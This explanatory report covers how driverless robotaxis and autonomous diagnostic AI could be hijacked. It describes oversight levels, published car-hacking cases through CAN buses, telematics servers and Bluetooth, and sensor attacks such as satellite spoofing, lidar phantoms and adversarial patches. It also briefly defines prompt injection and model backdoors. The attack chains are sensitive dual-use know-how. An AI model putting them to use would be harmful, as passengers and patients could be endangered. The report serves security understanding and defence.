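# Hijacking of driverless vehicles and diagnostic AI that work with little human oversight

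## What does it mean to hijack a driverless car or a diagnostic AI?

A driverless car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake with no person at the controls. Most driverless cars on public roads today are robotaxis, which passengers order through a phone app. Diagnostic AI is software that examines medical data, most often a scan or a photograph, and gives a finding such as "signs of diabetic eye disease". In most hospitals, this software assists a doctor, who makes the diagnosis. A few products are autonomous diagnostic systems, whose findings take effect without a clinician first reviewing the case.

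Hijacking a driverless car or a diagnostic AI means making it serve an attacker's aim while it keeps operating. The attacker might choose where the car goes, when it brakes, or what finding the diagnostic software issues. Altering a single X-ray so that the software clears a sick patient as healthy is a hijacking, even if the attacker never controls the software remotely.

Driverless cars and diagnostic AI have little in common mechanically, but in both, software acts on data from outside, and operators have begun to remove the person who used to check the result. A diagnostic error can take longer to notice. Witnesses see a car swerve, while a false "no disease" result may stay in a patient's file until the next examination.

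### Theft, outages and ordinary errors

Copying the trip histories of a robotaxi company's customers, or the eye photographs on a clinic's server, is data theft. It harms people's privacy but doesn't change how the cars drive or how the AI diagnoses patients, although stolen passwords or software may help someone hijack these systems later.

Denial of service means making a system unavailable. *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) describes a prank that Riley Walz organised against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Fifty people ordered a car to the same dead-end street at the same time, the cars piled up, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. An attacker could similarly deny service to an eye clinic by cutting its connection to the server that analyses its photographs. The clinic would then get no results rather than false ones, and its staff will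 notice.

An accidental failure can look just like an attack to a passenger. In the Chinese city of Wuhan, more than 100 robotaxis of the internet company Baidu stopped one evening, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* that the police blamed a "system malfunction" and did not elaborate, and nothing in its account points to an attacker. Accidental failure is routine in medicine. The eye-screening program LumineticsCore missed 25 of the 198 people with diabetic eye disease in the trial behind its US authorisation, according to the decision text of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which the medical-software company Innolitics has put online. One more missed case is poor evidence of an attack when a program misses about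 one sick patient in eight without any tampering.

The line between hijacking a car and disabling it is not always sharp. Walz's helpers used the app as any customer would, and every car went where its order sent it, so for a few minutes the cars served an outsider's aim while operating normally. The prank was still a denial of service because it ended with no rides for anyone. By the same reasoning, an attacker who tricks a car into braking for a nonexistent obstacle has hijacked it if it then drives on under false assumptions, but has disabled it if it stays where it is.

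Security engineers commonly sort risks by confidentiality, integrity and availability. The FDA decision on LumineticsCore lists all three, along with denial of service and malware, among the issues the device's maker had addressed. Theft breaches confidentiality, while hijacking breaches integrity, because the system keeps working with data or software that are no longer what they should be.

### From the sensors to the steering

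The driving stack is the chain of software that turns sensor data into a position, a picture of the scene, a planned path and control commands. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out the usual order of these steps in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones.

A driverless car's cameras record images, its lidar measures distances with laser pulses and its radar with radio waves, a satellite receiver gives its position, and inertial sensors register acceleration and turning. Localisation software works out where the car is, typically by comparing sensor data with a detailed map, because driving requires a position accurate to the lane, not only the street. Perception software detects vehicles, people and obstacles. Tracking software links these detections over time, so that a cyclist detected twice is treated as one cyclist, and prediction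 software estimates where each road user is heading. The planner then selects a driving action that fits both the route and the predicted movements of other road users, and the controller turns that action into steering, acceleration and braking.

An outsider can interfere with the first stage of this chain without touching the car's computers, by putting something misleading in view or sending false signals to a sensor. Zhang and colleagues centre their survey on whether the car then does anything dangerous. For that to happen, the error has to persist through every later stage. Cars combine several sensors, so if one gives a false reading, correct readings from the others may override it.

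Later stages can also make an error worse. Suppose an attacker sends false laser returns to a car's lidar to make it detect a phantom vehicle. The phantom must appear very close to the car to cause hard braking directly, and Zhang and colleagues judge this difficult against modern sensors at distances under five metres. A more distant phantom is easier to produce. If it moves and persists over many frames, the tracking software treats it as a real object, the prediction software extends its path into the car's own, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

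Zhang and colleagues do not cover network attacks or newer designs in which a single trained model handles most of the steps from camera image to driving action. Networks give attackers further ways in. A robotaxi exchanges data, commands and updates with its operator through equipment and servers known as telematics. This channel carries maps, new software, trip orders and remote assistance, in which a distant worker advises the car while it keeps control of its own steering and braking. A changed map would disturb localisation, and a changed software update could disturb any stage of the driving stack. If an attacker sent a false destination, every stage would work correctly but the car would take the passenger to the wrong place. A person with access to the car's internal network might also send commands straight to the brakes or steering, whatever the planner had decided.

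Hong lists the components that widen a robotaxi's attack surface (its possible entry points): dozens of electronic control units, cloud connections, satellite positioning, cameras, lidar, radar and the AI models themselves. Experts told him that attackers are more likely to target the systems around the car than to seize a whole vehicle remotely.

When an automated vehicle's software cannot continue the trip, it seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable state that usually means a stop. This helps against many faults and some attacks, but it is much weaker against a well-executed hijacking, because the software must first detect a problem, and false data that agree with one another give no sign of one. Stopping is also not always safe. Some passengers whose cars stopped on the Wuhan ring road were afraid to get out.

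### From the scanner to the patient record

In a hospital, a scanner or camera sends its images to an archive called PACS (picture archiving and communication system). The AI model receives a copy of the images and returns findings, which go into a report. The report then goes into the patient's record, where other doctors act on it.

LumineticsCore has a shorter version of this chain. A staff member takes two photographs of the back of each eye. A program on the clinic's computer sends them over the internet to the maker's server, where the analysis software checks whether the images are good enough and then whether disease is present. The server sends the result back to the same computer. The clinic therefore depends on its camera, its computer, the internet connection and a distant server that many clinics share.

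In radiology, these steps are becoming more closely linked. In June, DeepHealth (2026), a subsidiary of the US imaging company RadNet, announced software that puts AI findings and measurements directly into a draft report. Jason Sinner, a RadNet radiologist, said that "a structured report is already waiting when I open a case". This saves him time, but it also allows a false finding to reach the draft without anyone entering it. A radiologist still reviews and finalises the text.

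The effect of an attack depends on where in this chain an outsider alters something. If the change happens between the scanner and the archive, doctors and software will both later receive the false image. If it affects only the copy sent to the model, the archive still holds the true image, and a radiologist who looks at it may well disagree with the software. A change to the model can affect every patient whose images pass through it. An attacker who alters results on their way back from the model does not need to understand medical images, because a result may be a simple yes or no, and the attacker could also swap two patients' results.

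A less obvious target is the order in which radiologists read scans. In November 2026, the company a2z Radiology AI received European certification for software that detects 182 kinds of finding on CT scans and gives each a priority category, which a hospital's worklist can use to sort the scans. An attacker who lowered the priority of a brain haemorrhage would delay the radiologist's review without falsifying any diagnosis.

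Cars have one advantage over this chain, which is that their sensors overlap and collect fresh data from the road many times a second. A patient often has one scan from one machine and no second source to compare it with.

### The main kinds of attack

Network intrusion means breaking into a computer or connection that the system relies on and changing data or commands there. The target may be the car or the carmaker's server or, for a diagnostic AI, the scanner or the hospital's archive.

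Sensor spoofing means sending false signals to a sensor, such as fake satellite positioning signals that shift a car's apparent location.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gives a wrong answer, often one the attacker chose. In a medical image, the change can be too slight for a person to see. An adversarial patch is a visible kind of adversarial example, a pattern on paper or on a screen that an attacker has computed to mislead any model that processes a picture of it.

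Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that the model treats as an instruction although it is only data. It works because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel. It matters wherever such a model handles patients' messages or files, as in a Utah pilot in which AI renews prescriptions.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model or device that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. Ordinary tests before use will probably miss it because the tester does not know those conditions.

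These attacks require very different kinds of access. Someone who spoofs a sensor or puts up a patch generally has to be near the car, and affects passing vehicles. An intruder on a central server can work from anywhere and may reach a whole fleet. A backdoor requires access to the model, its training data or its hardware before delivery. Attackers can also combine methods, for example by breaking into an archive to plant an adversarial example there.

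### Who is watching

Human oversight is a person's ability to notice that a system is acting wrongly and to stop or correct it in time, so being present is not enough. One passenger in Wuhan read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, waited, pressed an SOS button when nobody came, and then climbed out of the car. The passenger had noticed the problem but could not get the car moving again.

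In the closest form of oversight, a person approves each act before it takes effect. a2z Radiology AI's product works this way. Its output helps to draft a report, but the physician independently reviews the complete study and remains responsible for the diagnosis. Driving has almost no oversight of this kind, because steering corrections come too quickly for a person to approve each one.

In a looser form of oversight, a person watches the system and intervenes when something looks wrong. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, began road tests in London this way in July 2026, with safety operators on board (Baidu, 2026). In the same week, it began tests in Hong Kong with no operator in the car.

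In the loosest form of oversight, nobody reviews individual cases. People may still look at statistics, audit a sample afterwards or answer a call for help, but no one can catch a particular wrong turn or false report before it takes effect. Driverless robotaxis and autonomous diagnostic systems belong in this category.

The degree of oversight depends on rules at least as much as on technology. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla has removed safety monitors from its cars in most of its cities, but that a monitor still rides along in the San Francisco Bay Area under California's permit rules. In medicine, The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* (2022) compares a Lithuanian product that reports on healthy chest X-rays without human help with one from the British company behold.ai. The British company said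 its product was also cleared to diagnose normal X-rays, but UK regulators at the time still required a radiologist to evaluate every decision it made.

### Robotaxis without a driver in late 2026

Waymo has the largest fleet in the United States. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put it in October at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, gives roughly 4,000 and cites a report by the news site Semafor, based on people familiar with the plans, that Waymo wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The number of trips is more certain because California's regulator collects it. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a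 day. Nearly half the miles are driven without a passenger, according to the same article, so nobody is aboard to notice if the car heads the wrong way.

Tesla's driverless service is much smaller than Waymo's and is changing fast. In August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, could still only infer that the cars in Austin were running without supervision. By 3 September the company claimed one million unsupervised miles, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo. That day it opened public rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, so no occupant can take over in an emergency. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, found that riders had logged only 518 of the Cybercabs on the state's list by late November. The piece appeared on a little-known site, and a registered car is not necessarily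 in service.

It is harder to tell how many Chinese robotaxis run without a person in the driver's seat. The developer Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*, but the report doesn't separate out those with an empty driver's seat. The Los Angeles Times put Baidu's total at more than 1,000 at the time of the Wuhan stoppage. Baidu (2026) reported in November that Apollo Go had reached 30 cities and more than 390 million autonomous kilometres, but "autonomous" kilometres can include some driven with an operator aboard. In the summer, the company reported that more than 220 million of 330 million kilometres had been fully driverless, so up to a third may have had an operator aboard.

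The figures for these four companies total somewhat more than 8,000 vehicles, though they date from different months and count different things. Any large city has far more ordinary cars than that. The concentration matters more to an attacker than the total, since about half of these vehicles belong to one operator.

### Diagnostic devices that report alone

The FDA authorised LumineticsCore in April 2018 under its earlier name, IDx-DR; Digital Diagnostics' *FDA permits marketing of LumineticsCore* confirms they are the same product. It was the first device on the US market to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, Managed Healthcare Executive reported, citing the FDA's statement.

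The software may determine on its own only whether an adult with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina that can lead to blindness), and only in people who have not been diagnosed with it before. The authorisation covers a single camera model. The software does not check for glaucoma or any other disease, and it does not choose a treatment. A positive result should lead to an immediate referral to an eye-care provider, a negative result to a repeat test at a later date, and a failed test to a retest or a referral.

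Under the FDA's labelling, physicians should review the result and advise the patient. This provides some oversight of the result, but not of the photograph, which a family doctor may not be able to judge. The staff who take the photographs are no better able to judge them. In the trial, the operators had no previous experience of photographing eyes and received four hours of training. The software found 87.4% of participants with the disease, including everyone in the more severe stages, and correctly cleared 89.5% of those without it. These are good figures for a screening test, but they come from unaltered images and don't measure how the software performs when someone has altered one.

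Other eye screeners have followed. The American Academy of Ophthalmology reported US clearance for EyeArt, which returns a result in under a minute and also covers sight-threatening retinopathy. Retinal Physician reported clearance for AEYE-DS with a handheld camera, which allows screening in places with no eye equipment.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes final reports on chest X-rays. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* explains that the AI produces the diagnosis on which later treatment decisions rest, with no doctor involved. According to the product's European register entry, reproduced on the site beudamed, ChestLink issues a report by itself only if it is confident that the X-ray shows nothing that calls for action. Every other study goes to a radiologist. Oxipit recommended that new customers first audit their existing imaging, then run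 the software under supervision for a while before letting it work alone. The Swedish company Sectra has since bought Oxipit, and ChestLink still holds its European certificate, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

Radiologists have resisted this step. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote jointly that autonomous AI was not ready for clinical use, because programs were too inconsistent and often did worse on patients from outside the places where they were developed. Oxipit responded with pilot programmes in which, by its own account, ChestLink made no clinically relevant errors, but neither side was writing about attackers.

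If an attacker makes one of these devices raise a false alarm, a specialist examines the patient or the X-ray and will probably find the mistake, but no specialist reviews a false all-clear. When ChestLink declares a patient healthy, the X-ray does not go to a radiologist, so an attacker who can falsify that result also removes the human check.

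## Can an attacker take control of a car through its networks or its maker's servers?

Researchers have taken control of ordinary cars through their electronics since 2010, in a few cases while the car was moving. What they could control depended mainly on whether the part they broke into could send messages to the engine, brakes and steering.

### The network inside the car

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called control units, each managing a part such as the engine, brakes, door locks or instrument panel. These units constantly exchange information. The instrument panel, for example, uses the wheel speeds to show how fast the car is going. Carmakers connect many of the units to one shared pair of wires, the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), instead of running a separate cable between every pair of units. The German supplier Bosch developed the CAN bus in the 1980s.

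A car usually has several such networks. Which?'s *We hacked a Ford Focus and a Volkswagen Polo* (2020), a test by the British consumer organisation, compares them to a nervous system that carries the signals for steering, braking and entertainment. The testers got into one of the Polo's networks.

A control unit broadcasts each message to every other unit on the same wires. The message starts with an identifier, a number that indicates its subject, such as wheel speed, and sets its priority if two units transmit at once. Up to eight bytes of data follow, then a checksum that lets the receivers detect whether electrical interference has garbled the message. The message does not identify its sender, so a brake unit cannot check whether a well-formed message with an expected identifier came from the proper control unit or from a laptop that someone has plugged in.

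Bosch's engineers designed CAN for a closed network, where every device came from the carmaker and interference was the main worry. Adding a way to verify the sender later is awkward because a cryptographic code takes up room in an eight-byte message, cheap processors have to compute and check it many times a second, and units from different suppliers have to share secret keys. *Automotive Cybersecurity*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, examines how CAN's technical limits constrain such schemes. Newer versions of CAN allow longer messages, and some carmakers now include a code in their most important messages.

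Even without such codes, access to the bus does not give an attacker complete control. The genuine unit keeps sending its own messages, which contradict the forged ones. A receiving unit may also reject a command that makes no sense at the car's current speed.

Outsiders could exploit the missing proof of sender once carmakers fitted units with radio connections. The infotainment unit, also called the head unit, runs the dashboard screen, the music and the phone calls. The telematics unit exchanges data with the maker's servers. Both are linked to the outside world and need some connection to the internal network, for instance to pass on a command to unlock the doors. An attacker who takes over one of these units may be able to use it to reach the internal network. Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025) reports on a study from Óbuda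 University and the University of Oslo that describes the CAN bus as the route towards the brakes, steering and acceleration.

Carmakers try to close this bridge with a gateway, a unit between the networks that passes on only certain messages. In an interview published by Kaspersky ICS CERT (2025), the industrial-security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, Alexander Kozlov called the head unit and the telematics module the least vulnerable devices in a car. They check a digital signature on their software, which few other units do, and an attacker who took over the head unit would still face a gateway that is hard to hack. His description fits only some of the attacks researchers have published.

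### From the diagnostic port to the highway

In 2010, Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego published *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*. They connected a laptop to the diagnostic port under the dashboard, which mechanics use to read fault codes, and sent messages over the car's internal networks. They could stop the engine, brake individual wheels and prevent the brakes from working when the driver pressed the pedal. They repeated some of these tests on a closed runway with the car moving.

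In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway and colleagues, from the same two universities, reported breaking into the same kind of car through a doctored music disc, a mechanic's diagnostic equipment, Bluetooth and the car's own mobile-phone connection. Each route led to the internal network, where the earlier driving tests had shown what an attacker could do. This answered the objection that someone who can plug a laptop into a car can also cut its brake lines, since none of these routes required the attacker to plug one in.

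Neither study drew much public attention, but Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek did in 2015 when they attacked a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) describes how they entered through the infotainment system and interfered with driving functions. A separate chip in that system handled messages to the car's internal network, and they replaced its software so that it would send messages of their choosing.

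The Wired journalist Andy Greenberg, who was driving the Jeep, reported at the time that the two researchers had limited control over it. On a highway near St. Louis, they disabled the transmission, so the accelerator no longer had any effect and the car slowed down in traffic. They disabled the brakes later, at low speed, in a parking area. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse, because the steering unit accepted electronic commands meant for automatic parking and rejected them in ordinary driving. Later accounts tend to omit these details. New Atlas' *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* lists steering, brakes and accelerator, which is correct but incomplete.

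Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. According to *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, the recall was to install a software update that fixed the flaw. The mobile operator Sprint also blocked the kind of connection Miller and Valasek had used. These measures closed the remote route, but messages on the Jeep's internal network still carried no proof of who sent them. In 2016, the pair plugged a laptop into a Jeep, bypassed the restriction on steering commands and turned the wheel at driving speed.

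### Through the company's servers

When an owner unlocks a car with a phone app, the app usually sends the request to the maker's server, which verifies the user's identity and then sends the command to the car's telematics unit. The car accepts the command because it comes from the maker's server. An attacker who gets a fraudulent request past the server's check therefore does not need to break into the car itself.

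The security researcher Sam Curry writes in *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* that he and several friends were experimenting with a scooter company's app when they accidentally switched on the horns and headlights of all its scooters for 15 minutes. This made them realise that nearly every car built in the previous five years had similar remote functions. A flaw in a maker's telematics server might let an outsider sound a car's horn, track the car, lock or unlock it, and start or stop the engine.

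Curry reports in *Hacking Subaru* that he and his colleague Shubham Shah found such a flaw in Subaru's connected-car service in November 2024. It gave them access to all the connected vehicles and customer accounts in the United States, Canada and Japan. An attacker who knew a licence plate, or a surname and postcode, could unlock or start the car and download a year of its location history, accurate to within five metres. The attacker could also "stop" the car remotely, but in services of this kind the command normally ends a remote start rather than braking the car.

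Shah and Curry found similar weaknesses at two unnamed carmakers in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* describes elementary mistakes. One company had left an internal test page open to the internet, and the code the page sent to visitors' browsers contained administrator passwords. The researchers used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to find an unprotected function on the server that let them overwrite customers' passwords. In Australia, the company also let users skip the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, which should have stopped the researchers.

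They could then unlock the doors and start the engines of cars in several countries, and read their location, mileage and fuel level. In the demonstration, they unlocked a test car. They did not report accessing gears, brakes or steering, or testing on a moving vehicle. Both carmakers fixed the flaws about two hours after receiving the findings, according to Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen*.

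In all these cases, the researchers could give only the commands that the maker had already built into its service. Most customer apps let the owner unlock the doors or start the engine but not steer at speed. An attacker who steals the owner's account gets the same functions, which could help them steal the car but not make it swerve on the road.

Kaspersky went further in an audit it presented in October 2025 and described in *Grand theft telematics* (2025). Working entirely over the internet, its researchers began with a wiki that a contractor of an unnamed carmaker used for internal notes. The wiki had a previously unknown flaw of a common type, SQL injection, which lets text typed into a web page run as a database command. The researchers used it to get a list of the contractor's users with scrambled passwords, some weak enough to guess. With the guessed passwords, they logged in to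 the contractor's task-tracking system, where they found login details for one of the carmaker's telematics servers.

The researchers carried out the rest of the attack through the carmaker's own systems. A badly configured firewall exposed internal servers, one of which held another contractor's login details. These gave the researchers full control of the telematics infrastructure, where they found a command for updating the software in the cars' telematics units. They used it to upload modified software and reach the CAN bus, which gave them access to the engine, the transmission and other systems.

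Shah and Curry could send only the commands on the maker's list. An attacker who changes the software in the car can go beyond that list, because the altered telematics unit can put its own messages on the bus. Kaspersky says attackers could force gear changes or turn off the engine while the vehicle is driving, but it does not report having done this to a moving car. Its announcement does not name steering or brakes among the systems reached. Kaspersky concluded that all of the manufacturer's connected vehicles were exposed.

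The audit is hard to reconcile with Kozlov's confidence in telematics modules, although both come from the same company. The audited unit may not have checked its software's signatures, or may have checked them badly. More likely, cars differ so much that a statement about what "a car" can withstand has little value without a model and a year.

### From within Bluetooth range

PCA Cyber Security, a firm in Budapest, used the more traditional method of attacking the car itself. In its laboratory, the firm demonstrated an attack on the Volkswagen ID.4, an electric car, to The Times, and Cybernews relayed the newspaper's report. The researchers got in through a flaw in the car's Bluetooth software, found that the administrator account had no password, and used two more flaws to get further in.

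They could turn up the heating, operate the wipers and sunroof, play a spoken message in the cabin and record a conversation through the emergency-call microphone. They also tracked the car's exact position while it was moving. Cybernews' list does not include steering or brakes. To begin the attack, a hacker would have to be within Bluetooth range, for example in a car driving nearby, and get the car or its driver to accept the connection. An attacker can exploit a flaw in a carmaker's server without doing either. Volkswagen took 18 months to start sending out a fix, while the two companies with vulnerable servers needed hours. A company can usually repair its own server faster than the software in hundreds of thousands of cars.

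The same firm had already gained more control over a 2020 Nissan Leaf. newmobility.news' *Hackers gain remote control of 2020 Nissan Leaf, including steering* (2025) describes how the firm started with Bluetooth, took over the infotainment system and moved through the internal networks until it could control the steering. The researchers needed only readily available tools. PC Gamer's *This remote control Nissan Leaf hack makes me almost thankful* reports that they could allegedly do this while the car was moving. If so, this is a stronger result than the remote steering of the Jeep in 2015, and the gateway that Kozlov relies on did not prevent it.

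Other companies can also introduce a weak point after the car has left the factory. In 2026, researchers at UC San Diego tested six add-on systems that let owners control a car over Bluetooth, and found critical flaws in three. Dealers install two of those three, according to the researchers' summary, *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*. UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers* puts the number of vulnerable cars at 2.2 million or more. An attacker could unlock the doors or immobilise the engine, but the researchers did not claim that an attacker could control the steering. The supplier released a patch in July, but owners have to install it themselves, and many may not know they have the device.

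### What 413 reported flaws can tell us

Demonstrations tend to feature dramatic attacks, so a broader collection of flaws is useful. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers published one in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026. They searched the US national vulnerability database for flaws in automotive software from January 2022 to September 2024, cross-checked them against other security sources and found 413. They sorted the flaws by type of software, severity and the stage of development at which each arose, and compared the results with research on 2010 to 2019.

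The largest group of flaws, 36.2%, was in external applications, meaning mobile apps, websites and cloud services connected to cars. Software built into the vehicle was second at 23.5%, according to Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy*. The share in external applications had nearly tripled since the earlier period. The University of Gothenburg's announcement, *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car*, presents this as a shift from the car's own computers to the services around it. Many of the flaws were well-known web weaknesses, including SQL injection, the type that Kaspersky's audit began with.

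New Atlas reports that about 45% of the flaws were rated high severity and another 16% critical, compared with 5% critical in an earlier study. These ratings follow a general scale for software, so a flaw that exposes a customer database can score high without helping an attacker reach the brakes. One documented flaw let an attacker on a Škoda's Wi-Fi crash the infotainment system under certain conditions.

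In a separate test, the team scanned 20 open-source projects used in automotive software and identified 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made code that programmers reuse). Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* notes that a vulnerable library in a project does not mean that every car with related software contains an exploitable version. The team acknowledges that its choice of projects, scanning tools and manual sorting limit the results.

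The study did not demonstrate a takeover of any car. Basu said the findings do not mean that every reported flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to driving controls, according to Sözcü. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Some of those attacks may have been on other products that use the same software.

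These counts also depend heavily on who is counting. The 413 flaws average about 38 per quarter, but PCA Cyber Security counted 265 in the first quarter of 2026 and 345 in the second, according to IT Brief UK's *Automotive cyber vulnerabilities surge 105%, PCA says* (2026). There may well have been a real increase, and IT Brief UK reports that PCA attributes part of the trend to the use of AI to find and exploit flaws. But PCA selects its cases by its own rules and sells security services to carmakers. The shift towards servers and apps is better supported than any particular growth rate, because the demonstrations by Shah, Curry and Kaspersky are also evidence for it.

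### What carries over to a driverless car

At first, Miller and Valasek could not steer the Jeep in forward gear because its steering unit accepted electronic commands only for parking. A driverless car cannot have this restriction because its computer has to steer and brake at every speed, including braking hard in an emergency. Its steering and brake units must therefore accept strong commands at any time, and an attacker who reached the right internal network could use these functions. The units could still reject an extreme command, such as full steering lock at highway speed, but the limits must be loose enough for the car to avoid a collision.

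The maker's or operator's server also matters more for a robotaxi than for an ordinary car, because it sends trip orders as well as handling door locks and remote starts. A flaw like the ones Shah and Curry found could therefore affect where the robotaxi goes. How much control an attacker would gain depends on what the car checks for itself before it follows an instruction.

Removing the driver makes some attacks easier and others harder. The 2010 experiment seemed impractical because the attacker needed time inside the car, but strangers may sit alone in a robotaxi for half an hour. Cabin cameras may discourage tampering, and an operator can lock or remove the diagnostic port. A hacker also can't get into a robotaxi by tricking its driver into accepting a Bluetooth connection.

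Carmakers respond that outsiders cannot reach the driving controls. Volkswagen told The Times that there had been no risk to the safety of its customers or vehicles at any time. This fits what PCA Cyber Security showed on the ID.4, apart from the danger of wipers stopping in heavy rain. But Volkswagen's statement covers only one set of flaws in certain cars, and PCA's work on the Leaf shows that it does not hold for every manufacturer.

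Waymo claims more broadly in its public safety reports that it isolates the computers that control steering and braking from the car's wireless connections. Basu recommends this kind of separation, which would stop an attack like the one on the Jeep if it works as described. The study of 413 flaws does not refute Waymo's claim, because it sorted reports of flaws and did not test any vehicle's internal barriers.

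But the isolation cannot be complete, because updates, trip orders and remote assistance all come from outside, and some of this data must reach the computers that decide how the car moves. The claim must mean that the car accepts only permitted kinds of data from a verified source. The car usually verifies software updates by checking a digital signature, which is reliable only if the operator keeps the signing key away from anyone who breaks into its servers. In Kaspersky's audit, the researchers took over the servers that sent the updates and were able to load their own software into the car.

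## Can a driverless car be steered by what it sees and senses?

An attacker who cannot break into a car's computers or its operator's servers can still interfere with what its sensors pick up. Cameras, lidar and satellite receivers respond to light and radio waves from any source, so the attacker needs no password. Researchers have produced false readings in every common type of sensor. Getting the car to go to a chosen destination is much harder, and researchers have only recently tried it. Most published attacks are designed to cause a crash, a sudden stop or a missed stop sign.

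### False satellite signals

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. Most civilian signals, like the messages on a CAN bus, carry no proof of who sent them, and they are very weak when they reach the ground, so a transmitter near the car can overpower them with imitations. Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey that the imitations have to match the real signals in frequency, phase and timing. In a "carry-off" attack, the attacker begins with signals that agree with the car's true position, slowly makes them stronger than the real ones, and only then shifts the position they indicate, so the receiver never detects a jump.

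The false position first affects localisation, the stage at which the car works out where it is. If the car places itself on the wrong street, its navigation may choose a wrong turn. If it places itself a metre or two to one side, it may steer out of its lane to correct an error that doesn't exist. Other stages of the driving software also depend on the car's position. Using recorded street data, Zhang and colleagues shifted a car's calculated position by less than a metre. All the other vehicles then appeared displaced, and in one case the software predicted that a vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

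Satellite spoofing usually controls a car's reported position only to within metres, and a traffic lane is three to four metres wide. A driverless car also checks its satellite position against its inertial sensors and its map. Many cars combine these sources with a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position from its last position and movement, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter gives less weight to sources with larger expected errors. Many versions also reject a measurement too far from the prediction, such as a sudden jump of 30 metres.

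The survey describes an attack by Shen and colleagues, who found a gap in this protection. At some moments, the other sources are so uncertain that the satellite position dominates. By spoofing the satellite signal at those moments, they shifted the combined position far enough to take a car off the road in their tests. The attacker has to keep the false signal going while the car moves, which the survey identifies as the main bottleneck.

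### False laser returns

Lidar sends out a laser pulse and times its echo. An attacker can aim another laser at the sensor and fire pulses that arrive while it is waiting for an echo. If these pulses match the sensor's own closely enough, the sensor registers points where nothing stands, and enough of these points form a phantom vehicle. An attacker can also overwrite the real echoes from a vehicle or pedestrian so that it disappears from the lidar data. A phantom can make the car brake, and a missing vehicle can lead to a collision, but neither gives the attacker much control over where the car goes.

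It is difficult to hit the lidar sensor of a moving car because the false pulses cover only a narrow angle. Nearby phantoms are difficult to create because a close object returns a dense cloud of points, which the attacker would have to imitate. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, although researchers have attacked some of these too.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles. They found that attacks on lidar and radar mostly assume an attacker who knows how the software that interprets the data works internally. Few people outside the company that developed it would have that knowledge. Attacks that did not rely on it were mostly on cameras.

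### Patterns on signs, roads and vehicles

Anything in a camera's view can affect its image, so an attacker may need only a printer. An adversarial patch on a sign can make the perception software read it as a different sign. A patch on the back of a vehicle can make the software miss the vehicle or misjudge its position. Sato and colleagues misled lane-keeping software with patterns that looked like dirt on the road. Others have used projectors, which can briefly display a pattern on a sign and leave nothing behind.

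*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes a test of sign recognition in a commercially available car. The researchers altered speed-limit signs in ways meant to escape human attention, without knowing how the car's software worked. They report that the signs consistently fooled the car in real driving. This is stronger evidence than a test on stored photographs, but it covers only sign reading. A misread speed limit might make a car drive too fast, but it would not determine the car's route.

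The main difficulty with a printed patch is that its pattern is fixed, while its size, angle and lighting in the camera's view change as the car approaches. Attackers therefore compute patterns that work on average across many distances, angles and lighting conditions. This helps, but a patch that fools the system in one video frame may still fail in the next.

### Why most errors die out

A camera delivers many frames a second, and the driving software does not act on each one separately. If the perception software misses a pedestrian in a single frame, the tracking software normally keeps the pedestrian on record while it waits for the next detection. To make the pedestrian disappear, an attacker has to fool the perception software in frame after frame. In earlier work on trajectory prediction, Zhang and colleagues found it much harder to sustain an error over six frames than to cause it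 in one.

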